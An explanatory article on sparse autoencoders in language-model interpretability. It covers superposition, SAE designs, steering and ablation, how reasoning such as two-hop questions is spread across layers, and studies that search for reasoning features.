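# Sparse autoencoder features and reasoning computed across several layers of a language model

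## Sparse autoencoders and the layers of a transformer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that translates the internal activity of a larger network into units, called features, that people can often interpret. Researchers use SAEs mostly on large language models, whose activity at any one point is a list of hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers. The SAE rewrites that list as a combination of a few active features from a set of thousands or millions, called a dictionary. For example, one feature may respond to program code and another to French text. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a network does by its internal parts and steps.

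An ordinary SAE covers one layer of a language model. Models often have dozens of layers, and a single step of reasoning may depend on successive computations in several of them. This mismatch matters most to researchers looking for reasoning features, meaning features that respond to reasoning itself, whatever the wording.

### The path of one token

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass every token through the same stack of layers. The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector learned in training. *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes this embedding as the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

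Each layer has two blocks. The first, attention, brings in information from other positions. It computes a "query" vector for the current position and compares it with a "key" vector at that position and each earlier one. It then averages the "value" vectors at these positions, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query more closely. A causal mask sets the weight of all later positions to zero, so no token draws on later text (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). The second block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The units between the two matrices are the model's neurons.

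If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes (leaving out some rescaling):

u = h + Attention(h)

h′ = u + MLP(u)

Both blocks add to the stream without overwriting it, so the stream after layer 20 is the embedding plus every update from the first 20 layers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition and adds that the stream is the only channel between components at different layers and positions. This description dates back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

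Some recent models do not use the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a series of models that have several parallel streams and remix them between layers. In the model described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), each layer receives a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with new weights computed for every token. Such designs make "the state after layer 20" harder to define. GPT-2 and Gemma 2, which much SAE research uses, keep the plain sum.

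### Superposition, and why researchers moved away from neurons

Early attempts to interpret transformers by looking at neurons one by one went badly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. For example, Zhao describes a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

The standard explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a space has dimensions, as overlapping directions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. A model may have use for many more features than that, and it can fit them in if it lets the directions overlap a little. Suppose feature i has the unit-length direction wᵢ and the strength xᵢ, and the state is the sum of all active features. Measuring feature i by the dot product of the state with wᵢ then gives

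xᵢ + the sum, over every other active feature j, of (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ

The first term is the feature's true strength, and the other terms are interference. If few features are active at once, most of the interfering terms are zero and the reading stays usable. Common features interfere with others more often than rare ones do, so this way of storing features suits rare ones better. Under superposition, a single coordinate mixes contributions from many directions, so it is hard to interpret even if every direction has a clear meaning.

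Researchers now dispute how far this describes real neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, October 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons in image models. It also estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, reports that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model on each pass raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. On the other side, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai,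 2026) reports tests of 23 open models in which larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

These results weaken the case against neurons in the MLP blocks, but they do not settle how to interpret the residual stream. The stream has no neurons. It is the sum of everything the blocks have written so far, and interpreting it still requires a set of directions.

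### What an SAE computes

An SAE learns such a set from data. Researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record its activation vectors at one chosen place, and train the SAE to rebuild those vectors. The language model itself stays fixed. In the basic version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an encoder turns the activation x into a code z with one number per feature, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂:

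z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of E is the direction that one feature reads, and the matching column of D is the direction that it writes. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first part penalises bad reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with total activation and so pushes most features to zero, with λ setting its strength. Without some pressure toward sparsity, the features would mean little, because a dense code can be rotated into countless others that reconstruct x equally well. Zhao points out that even with this pressure, training cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data.

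The L1 penalty has a side effect. It charges for the strength of a feature as well as for its presence, so the SAE learns to report strengths that are too low, a bias known as shrinkage. Two later designs avoid it:

- **TopK**, which Gao and colleagues adopted, drops the penalty, keeps the k largest values in the code and sets the rest to zero. The number k then needs choosing. In a synthetic test with 128 known features, cited by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 and 23.4% at k = 50. TopK also spends the same number of features on every input, however simple. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this by sharing one budget across a batch of inputs.
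- **JumpReLU** gives each feature its own threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty counts active features and ignores their strength. Such a count jumps in steps and gives training no slope to follow, so Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, estimate a slope from the values that fall close to the threshold. On the model Gemma 2 9B their SAEs rebuilt activations at least as well as TopK ones at the same sparsity.

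No design rebuilds the activation perfectly, and researchers call the difference, x − x̂, the error term. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, then replaced the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction as GPT-4 ran. The quality of GPT-4's predictions dropped to about that of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

### A small example with numbers

In a small example, the activation has two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, with unit-length directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). For simplicity, the encoder and decoder use the same directions and no constants, so each entry of the code is the dot product of the activation with one of these directions, with negative values set to zero.

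| What is active | Activation x | Dot products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | Code z | Rebuilt x̂ | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 at strength 5 | (−3, 4) | −3, 5, −1.4 | (0, 5, 0) | (−3, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Features 1 and 2, each at strength 5 | (2, 4) | 2, 2, −4.4 | (2, 2, 0) | (0.8, 1.6) | (1.2, 2.4) |

With one feature active, the SAE gets everything right, although three features share two dimensions. With two active, it picks the correct pair but gives each a strength of 2 instead of 5. The features interfere because d₁ · d₂ is −0.6, so each changes the other's strength by −0.6 × 5 = −3. A trained SAE can do somewhat better, because its encoder can read along different directions from those its decoder writes along, but crowding always reduces accuracy somewhat.

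The first row also shows shrinkage. If feature 2 has strength s, the loss with an L1 penalty is (5 − s)² + λs, which is lowest at s = 5 − λ/2. At λ = 1 this gives a strength of 4.5, although the true strength is 5. A JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1 would give the full 5 and would also keep both 2s in the second row. TopK with k = 1 would recover the first row exactly but lose one of the two features in the second.

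### Steering and ablation

A feature that fires on a certain kind of text may not affect what the model does next, so researchers test its effect by intervening while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation, and ablation sets the feature to zero. According to Zhao, ablation roughly tests whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour and steering tests whether it is sufficient, in both cases only for the prompts tested.

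The error term complicates ablation. Suppose someone ablates feature 2 in the second row of the table. Replacing the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction gives (2, 0), which removes the feature but also discards the error term. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that keeps the error term by subtracting from the activation only what the SAE attributes to the feature, here 2 × d₂. That gives (3.2, 2.4). The true state without feature 2 is (5, 0), so even this edit removes only part of the feature when the SAE has underestimated it.

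Both tests can also mislead for reasons unrelated to reconstruction. If the model has a second route to the same answer, ablating a feature that it really uses may change nothing. Steering can also change an answer without revealing how the model normally reaches it. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a case, due to Makelov and colleagues, where an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway that had been dormant until the edit.

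### Computation up the layers and along the text

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Most searches for reasoning features begin with this text because it is easy to collect and to compare with direct answers. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn that a feature that mainly detects the word "wait" can separate chains of thought from other text very well, and that steering it can make a model write "wait" more often, even if the feature has nothing to do with reflection or backtracking.

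Chain of thought also makes the word "reasoning" ambiguous, because a transformer can carry a computation forward through its layers or through the text it writes. Suppose a model is asked how many legs two spiders have. If it answers at once, it has to recall that a spider has eight legs and double that number within its layers. If it first writes "a spider has eight legs", it can read that intermediate result back when it produces the next tokens.

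Attention in layer 21 reads earlier positions as layer 20 left them, so a result that first appears at layer 20 can reach later positions only from layer 21 upward. Information never moves back down within the network. It can return to the first layer only through a written token, which the model takes as new input and processes through every layer again. A long chain of thought therefore gives the model many more sequential steps than a single pass through its layers can.

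An SAE at layer 20 produces one code for each token, so it can be used to follow a chain of thought across the text, but not computation across the layers. Gao and colleagues placed theirs five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, where they expected many features that were not yet specialised for predicting the next token. The residual stream at that point contains the sum of what earlier layers have added, but not a record of which layer added what. The activation (2, 4) from the example might come from a single layer, or from one layer that wrote (2, 0) and another, ten layers later, that wrote (0, 4). The SAE returns the same code in both cases, and the code doesn't show how later layers will use the activation.

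Researchers can instead train SAEs on the output of a single attention or MLP block, which isolates what that block contributed but leaves out the rest. Other tools cover more than one point in the model. Transcoders learn to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input, and crosscoders learn one dictionary for several layers. An SAE describes the state at only one layer, so whether these tools are needed depends on how models reason. If each intermediate result ends up in the residual stream as a clear direction, an SAE at the right layer should find it. But if several layers build a result jointly, which researchers call cross-layer superposition, there may be no single layer where an SAE can find it.

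## How one piece of reasoning can be spread over several layers

A feature can involve several layers because the layers work in sequence, build it together, or carry it forward in the residual stream after one layer has written it. An SAE trained on a single layer captures a different part of the computation in each case.

Layers work in sequence when an early layer produces a result and a later one computes something new from it. Suppose a model computes that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. An SAE at a middle layer may have an active feature for Texas, and an SAE near the end may have one for Austin, but neither SAE contains the step from Texas to Austin.

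Layers can also build one feature jointly, through cross-layer superposition. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, explain how this can arise. Because all layers add to the same stream, two neighbouring layers act almost like parallel branches, except that the later one can also read what the earlier one wrote. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can split one step between two of them. In a made-up example, the MLP blocks of layers 12 and 13 both write along the same direction, with these strengths:

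| Text about | Layer 12 writes | Layer 13 writes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Tennessee | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cattle | 0 | 2 | 2 |

An SAE trained on the MLP output of layer 12 would find a feature that mixes Texas with Tennessee, and one trained on the MLP output of layer 13 would find a feature that mixes Texas with cattle. Texas stands out only in the sum of the two outputs, where a later layer that ignores values below 3 would respond to Texas alone. An SAE trained on the residual stream after layer 13 could find a clean Texas feature, but after layer 12 the feature would still be mixed. The two layers together carry out a single step of reasoning.

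In the simplest case, a feature written by layer 5 persists because no later layer removes it. Separate SAEs on layers 5 to 25 will each learn their own copy. The result looks like a chain of 21 features, each causing the next, although the model computed nothing new after layer 5.

In a hypothetical example from Lindsey and colleagues, features 1 and 2 are in the stream by layer L. The MLP blocks of layers L+2 and L+3 together combine them into feature 3, and all three are still there at layer L+4. Separate SAEs at each layer would need 13 features to describe this (two features at five layers, plus the third at three layers), but the computation has three features and one step. The number of layers where a feature appears is therefore a poor guide to how many steps the model took, because only work done in sequence counts as multi-step computation.

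The same researchers looked for these patterns in an 18-layer model, using a crosscoder trained on all its layers. Most features were strongest at one layer and faded, often gradually, in the layers before and after it. Many kept a substantial presence across most of the model. Their directions also changed from layer to layer, even where the features stayed strong, so a persistent feature is often not a fixed vector. The evidence that several layers build a feature together is weaker. Lindsey and colleagues note that a feature's growth over several layers is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but could also mean that one layer produced the feature and the next amplified it.

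### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known example of steps in sequence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completed the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", without first writing "Texas". It might have worked out the state internally or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

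The researchers traced the answer with an attribution graph, a map of how active features influence each other on one prompt. They grouped the features by meaning. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated a group labelled "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then contributed to "say Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut that worked alongside this two-step path.

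The graph describes a stand-in for the model's MLP blocks, so the researchers then tested it on the model itself by pushing groups of features below zero. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

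They also swapped the intermediate state, Texas, for California, using features from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A fixed link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, and in those the replacement was not a US state.

The swap by itself shows that later layers can use a representation that researchers insert. The suppression tests add evidence that Haiku was already relying on its representation of Texas. Some of the measured effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees part of the result. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's answer. They also chose to present cases that worked, and their graphs gave them satisfying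 insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Arora and colleagues found a similar path in another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using plain MLP neurons. From 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer, they picked 23 with telling descriptions and sorted them into six groups. With layers numbered from 0 to 31, the groups lie at these depths:

| Group | Layers with selected neurons |
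|---|---|
| Dallas | 0, 5 |
| State | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21 |
| Capital | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Texas | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 17, 21, 23 |
| Say Austin | 30, 31 |

Changing a group's strength changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state". In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state. The researchers picked the 23 neurons by hand, so the table doesn't show every neuron involved. Still, no layer in it has neurons from all six groups, and the "say Austin" neurons come last.

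### Early experiments on hidden two-hop reasoning

Researchers call a question like the one about Dallas a two-hop question, and the unstated middle term, here Texas, the bridge entity. In 2024, two groups tested much larger sets of two-hop questions on open models.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested three LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they converted the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" directly into token probabilities and checked whether "Stevie" was more likely than in a prompt with a different song or relation. To test the second hop, they nudged that hidden state in the direction that most increased the probability of "Stevie" and checked whether the model's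 prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

The first test succeeded about 70% of the time and the second about 60%, against 50% by chance for each. Both succeeded on the same prompt about 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. Results varied widely between kinds of question. For up to 23% of the 52 kinds, both tests succeeded on more than 64% of prompts. Larger models did better on the first hop (78% at best for the largest, 71% for the smallest) but no better on the second. Yang and colleagues think their figures may be a lower bound, partly because each test follows the effects of a change at only one layer, and the first hop may also affect the answer through other layers.

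In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied where in the model each hop takes place. They built 82,020 two-hop questions and tested six models with 32 to 80 layers. For each model, they removed questions it could answer without the source entity or without the first relation, since it might be using a shortcut. To read a hidden state, they used Patchscopes, a method that inserts the state into a second prompt asking for a short description and lets the model write out what the state contains.

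In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average, at the last token of the source entity's name. The final answer first became readable at layer 13.5 on average, at the last token of the question. These averages cover only the cases where the method worked, which was 46% of correctly answered questions for the bridge entity and 74% for the answer. Between the two points, mostly in the middle layers, the researchers found information passing from the earlier token to the last one. They detected this partly by blocking attention between the two tokens and checking whether the answer changed.

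Given this order, a model may fail when it resolves the first hop late, because the remaining layers may not hold the fact it needs for the second. To test this, Biran and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong although it could answer each hop separately. They copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. This "back-patching" produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions, depending on the model and the token. They counted a question as a success if any pair of layers worked. The result therefore shows that many of these failures can be repaired, but back-patching isn't a practical way to do it because nobody would know the right pair in advance.

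The bridge entity also becomes readable at the last token, but in three of the six models the answer becomes readable there first, on average. The step-by-step order is clear only when one compares different token positions.

### Newer models and disputes about the order of steps

The models in these experiments were weak at such questions by current standards. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* describes a January 2026 test with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Models had to answer without a chain of thought. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that GPT-6 Astra has since done much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on similar questions. Redwood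 Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a wider range of tasks. It finds that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, correctly answers half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that frontier models can answer at this rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

In the January test, Gemini 3 Pro's scores rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions when the question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. Filler tokens can't carry results back to the first layer, because their text is fixed in advance. They add positions where the model can work in parallel, but no extra layers. Hidden reasoning may therefore spread across positions as well as layers.

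*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the step-by-step account. The researchers used Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops. On two-hop questions, Llama 3 8B showed the expected order: the bridge entity became readable at the source entity at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the last token at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2, before even the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. The researchers propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including likely answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them.

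A model does not necessarily use an answer at layer 4 just because someone can read it out there. Liu and colleagues tested this by disturbing hidden states. In GPT-J, an older and weaker model, disturbing the early layers did more damage at the last few tokens than at the source entity. In Llama 3 8B, it did much less damage at the last few tokens than at the source entity. Early guesses may therefore matter most in models that are bad at the task, and the inversion does not rule out step-by-step reasoning in better ones.

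Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, go further in questioning the two steps. When they added a small training task in which the model repeats the bridge entity, even a one-layer transformer could answer new two-hop combinations by associating the subject directly with the answer. In larger models that they fine-tuned, correct answers also coincided with such a direct association.

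Other results support successive steps. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studied puzzles where Gemma-2-27B has to infer from examples that it should map a city to the capital of its country. The model first represented the country, which the prompt never names, using a very small set of attention heads. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two to four hops. The number of layers the models needed grew linearly with the number of hops, and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially. The paper also explains theoretically why the extra depth is necessary. So a direct association can replace a two-step computation in some settings, but it does not seem to remove the need for depth in general.

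### Why a list of states may not reveal the operation

These disputes are hard to settle by reading hidden states, because different operations can produce the same states. If "Texas" is readable at one layer and "Austin" at a later one, the model may have used Texas to find Austin, or it may have recalled Austin directly from Dallas, with Texas as a by-product. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models correctly retrieved the bridge entity but their higher layers often did not use it.

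A small calculation shows the problem. Let a be the strength of a "Texas" feature and b the strength of a "say a capital" feature, each either 0 or 1. Suppose an MLP block reads both and computes

c = ReLU(a + b − 1)

Suppose feature a is 1 when a text is about Texas, b is 1 when it asks for a capital, and a block computes c, which is 1 only if a and b are both 1. Then c could serve as "say Austin". An SAE on the block's input would give a and b, and another on its output would give c. But if every text about Texas in the sample also asks for a capital, c always equals a, and the recorded codes would be the same if the block only copied a. An intervention that holds a at 1 and sets b to 0 can distinguish the two cases, because c would be 0 if the block combines a and b and 1 if it copies a.

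A larger sample might include the missing case, but the weights between the two states would still perform the operation, and SAE training does not use those weights.

### The argument against activation-space methods

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong written at Apollo Research, turns this point into a general criticism. It distinguishes "features of the activations", which capture statistical patterns in a layer's activity, from "features of the model", which the model uses in its computations. The post argues that a method that studies each layer in isolation will probably find features of the activations.

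One of its examples is a layer that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers read color and shape separately, so the model uses two variables. An SAE with four features will learn one for each kind of object, because that code is sparser, with only one feature active at a time. In a reply to a comment, the authors add that for larger sets of combinations the separate variables can be the sparser code. The SAE would then learn those variables because they are sparser, even if the model was using the combinations. If SAEs split up reasoning as they do the colored shapes, a general operation such as checking a result might show up as many features, one for each subject.

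In another example, an MLP approximates x² with ten neurons, each computing ReLU(ax + b) with its own constants. The next matrix uses only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, the weighted sum that comes close to x². Nothing in the activations distinguishes that direction from others, so an SAE will probably return different ones. The right direction can be found from the next matrix or, as a commenter pointed out, from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* makes the related claim that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary for its activations.

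Several commenters thought the post's title went too far. One argued that an SAE that finds "red square" is still useful, even if the model treats red and square separately, because researchers can recover the rest from later computation. The authors answered that the same defence would apply to raw neurons, which represent the activations without error. They thought anyone who must consult later computation to find the right features has already accepted their argument. They also agreed that the argument is not conclusive. It rests mainly on constructed examples, which show that an SAE can go wrong in these ways but not how often it does in a real language model.

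The post lists crosscoders and transcoders among the possible remedies, but a commenter described a case where they would fail too. Suppose the data happen to lie on a complicated curve in a plane, and an MLP rotates the plane without using the curve. A crosscoder trained on both sides of the MLP would still break the curve into many small features, and so would a transcoder trained to predict the rotated points. The authors agreed. They consider these methods a step in the right direction but doubt that the basic version of any public method handles all of their examples. A dictionary that covers several layers can therefore connect states that a single-layer SAE leaves separate, but still describe them in terms the model does not use.

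### Whether one late layer could be enough

Another commenter objected that a layer's activations contain all the information the model needs for its prediction. If each layer only adds to the residual stream, an SAE at a late layer should have access to the results of every earlier step.

The premise is correct if it refers to the residual stream at all token positions together, since later layers can still read the earlier positions. But it is equally true of the embeddings before the first layer, which fully determine the output given the model's weights. Nobody expects a dictionary of those embeddings to show how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. The information also has to be in a form that an SAE can pick out.

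A late layer is a better place to look than the embeddings if intermediate results stay readable, which they do only some of the time. Most of the crosscoder features in the 18-layer model faded after their peak. Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity at the last token in 25% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly. Even if a late layer preserved both "Texas" and "Austin", the two features would not show which came first or whether one led to the other.

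How much this spread across layers matters depends on what a researcher wants to know. One SAE may be enough to check whether a model has retrieved Texas, if it covers a layer and a token position where Texas is readable. To show that the model used Texas to reach Austin, the researcher also has to change the Texas feature and see whether the answer changes, as in the experiment on Haiku. To find out how the model got from Texas to Austin, the researcher has to follow the computation through the layers in between.

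## Searching for reasoning features at a single layer

Many researchers who look for reasoning features want to detect when a model is checking a result, backtracking or expressing doubt, and to make it do more or less of that. They don't need to trace a computation through the layers, so one layer may be enough. If uncertainty about a result changes what the model writes next, later layers must be able to read it from the residual stream, and an SAE might find the direction they read. Chain of thought also helps, because the model writes out its steps and an SAE at one layer can follow them from token to token.

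An SAE doesn't label its features, and the dictionaries in these studies contain between about 1,000 and 65,536 of them. Researchers select candidate reasoning features based on either when a feature is active or what happens when they amplify it.

### Contrasts between two kinds of text

The simplest method compares each feature's average activation on two sets of text and keeps the features with the largest difference. The features it keeps depend heavily on the choice of text. Worked solutions and news articles, for example, differ in subject, length and punctuation as well as in reasoning.

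To cancel such differences, *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the same solution. For each of 100 mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 wrote one version that describes the steps in words and another that gives only the calculations. The researchers ranked features by the absolute difference in average activation between the two versions. A feature for commas scores near zero because it is about equally active in both. High-ranking features included one for statements about relations between variables and one for numeric expressions. This ranking favours any feature whose activation differs between prose and notation, whether or not the feature is involved in reasoning.

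The researchers then steered R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1, with a high-ranking feature at layer 15. Accuracy on 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 82.67% to 85.67%, a gain of nine questions. On three other mathematics sets it rose by 1.7 to 4.8 points. Li and colleagues also steered the model without an SAE, using a direction computed directly from the activations. This matched the feature's result on GSM8K, did better on two of the other sets and fell 0.4 points short on the last, so the gains don't depend on having isolated a feature.

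### ReasonScore: activity around reasoning words

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) first looked for words that are much more frequent in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces than in reference solutions to the same problems, and dropped those that are also common in books. From the rest they chose ten words that signal uncertainty, reflection or exploration, such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively".

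Their metric, ReasonScore, favours features whose activity is concentrated near these words. "Near" means from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it, because a feature involved in a change of direction should be active as the model approaches the change and as it moves on. Let pᵢ be feature i's share of all feature activity near the words, and qᵢ its share everywhere else. Then

ReasonScoreᵢ = pᵢ × Hᵢ^0.7 − qᵢ

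The entropy Hᵢ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it is active around only one to 1 if it is equally active around all of them. If pᵢ is 0.002 and qᵢ is 0.0005, the score is 0.0015 for a feature that responds to all ten words equally, about 0.0004 for one that responds to two, and −0.0005 for one that responds only to "wait". The formula rules out detectors of a single word, but a feature that detects all ten words and nothing else would score very well.

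Galichin and colleagues applied the metric to layer 19 of the 32 layers of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They kept the 200 highest-scoring of 65,536 features, inspected each by hand and judged that 46 matched uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then amplified each of the 46 while the model solved MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four.

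The researchers tested the nine best features, and one that shortened answers, on two more benchmarks: AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics contest, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows some of the results as percentage accuracy, based on a majority vote over four answers.

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per MATH-500 trace |
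|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 | 3,900 |
| 4395 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 52.0 | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 4,700 |
| 61104 | 66.7 | 95.0 | 53.0 | 3,600 |
| 3942 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 46.5 | 3,400 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 2.2% and reasoning traces that are 20.5% longer, but these figures come from different features. Feature 4395 produced the 2.2-point gain, with traces about 5% longer. Feature 16778 produced the 20.5% increase in length, with a gain of 0.8 points. Feature 61104 produced a gain of 1.8 points with shorter traces, so longer reasoning does not explain the improvements. The 2.2-point gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used MATH-500 both to choose the features and to report the result. They did not use AIME or GPQA to choose the features, but the largest gain on AIME is four problems.

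Galichin and colleagues also tested where the features come from. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and then continued its training on the reasoning model, on reasoning text, or on both. They counted a feature as present if the SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. None of the 46 features was present in the base model's SAE or after continued training on the reasoning model with ordinary text. Continued training on the base model with reasoning text produced 4% of them, and using both the reasoning model and reasoning text produced 51% to 60%, depending on the order of training. These results link the features to reasoning training and not just to the text. But such training also changes when a model writes "wait" or "alternatively", so features that control those words could appear in the same way.

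### SAE-Steering: effects on keywords, then on behaviour

A feature can be active near "wait" without influencing whether the model backtracks. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects features by their effects. Its method, SAE-Steering, searches for features that control one of five strategies: restating the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying a result by other means, and exploring a hypothesis.

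It begins with a filter that takes little compute. For each strategy, the researchers collect keywords from passages that show it. To estimate how much each feature raises the score of each token, they multiply the feature's writing direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores. A feature passes if at least two of the ten tokens whose scores it raises most are keywords, and it raises each of those keywords' scores by more than 0.1. The filter kept 143 of 65,536 features in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 357 in Qwen3-8B.

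The researchers put the remaining candidates through a slower test. They amplify one feature at a time for 512 tokens, starting from partial answers to old AIME problems. GPT-4o judges whether the steered continuation shows the strategy more clearly than an unsteered one. For each strategy, the researchers use the feature with the highest success rate.

In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 61% of the features that passed the keyword filter could control a strategy, compared with 33% of an equal number chosen by ReasonScore. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 52% and 27%. On recent AIME problems, the best features produced the intended strategy in 76% of cases, averaged over both models and all strategies. Steering vectors computed from labelled examples did so in 62% of cases, and directly raising the keywords' scores did so in 41%.

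Fang and colleagues take the last comparison as evidence that the features encode strategies and not just keywords. In one example, boosting words such as "another" made the model write "another value" and go on testing values as before, while steering with the feature made it look for another approach. But the SAEs in these experiments use the output of the last layer. A direction added there passes through no further layers, so it can only raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens. It does this across the whole vocabulary, while the baseline boosts a few words. The comparison therefore shows that a broad pattern of token preferences steers better than a narrow one, which could be true even if the feature concerns wording. A separate test on Qwen3-8B provides better evidence about where strategies are encoded. Features from layers beyond 20 also gave strong control, while those from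 shallow layers gave little.

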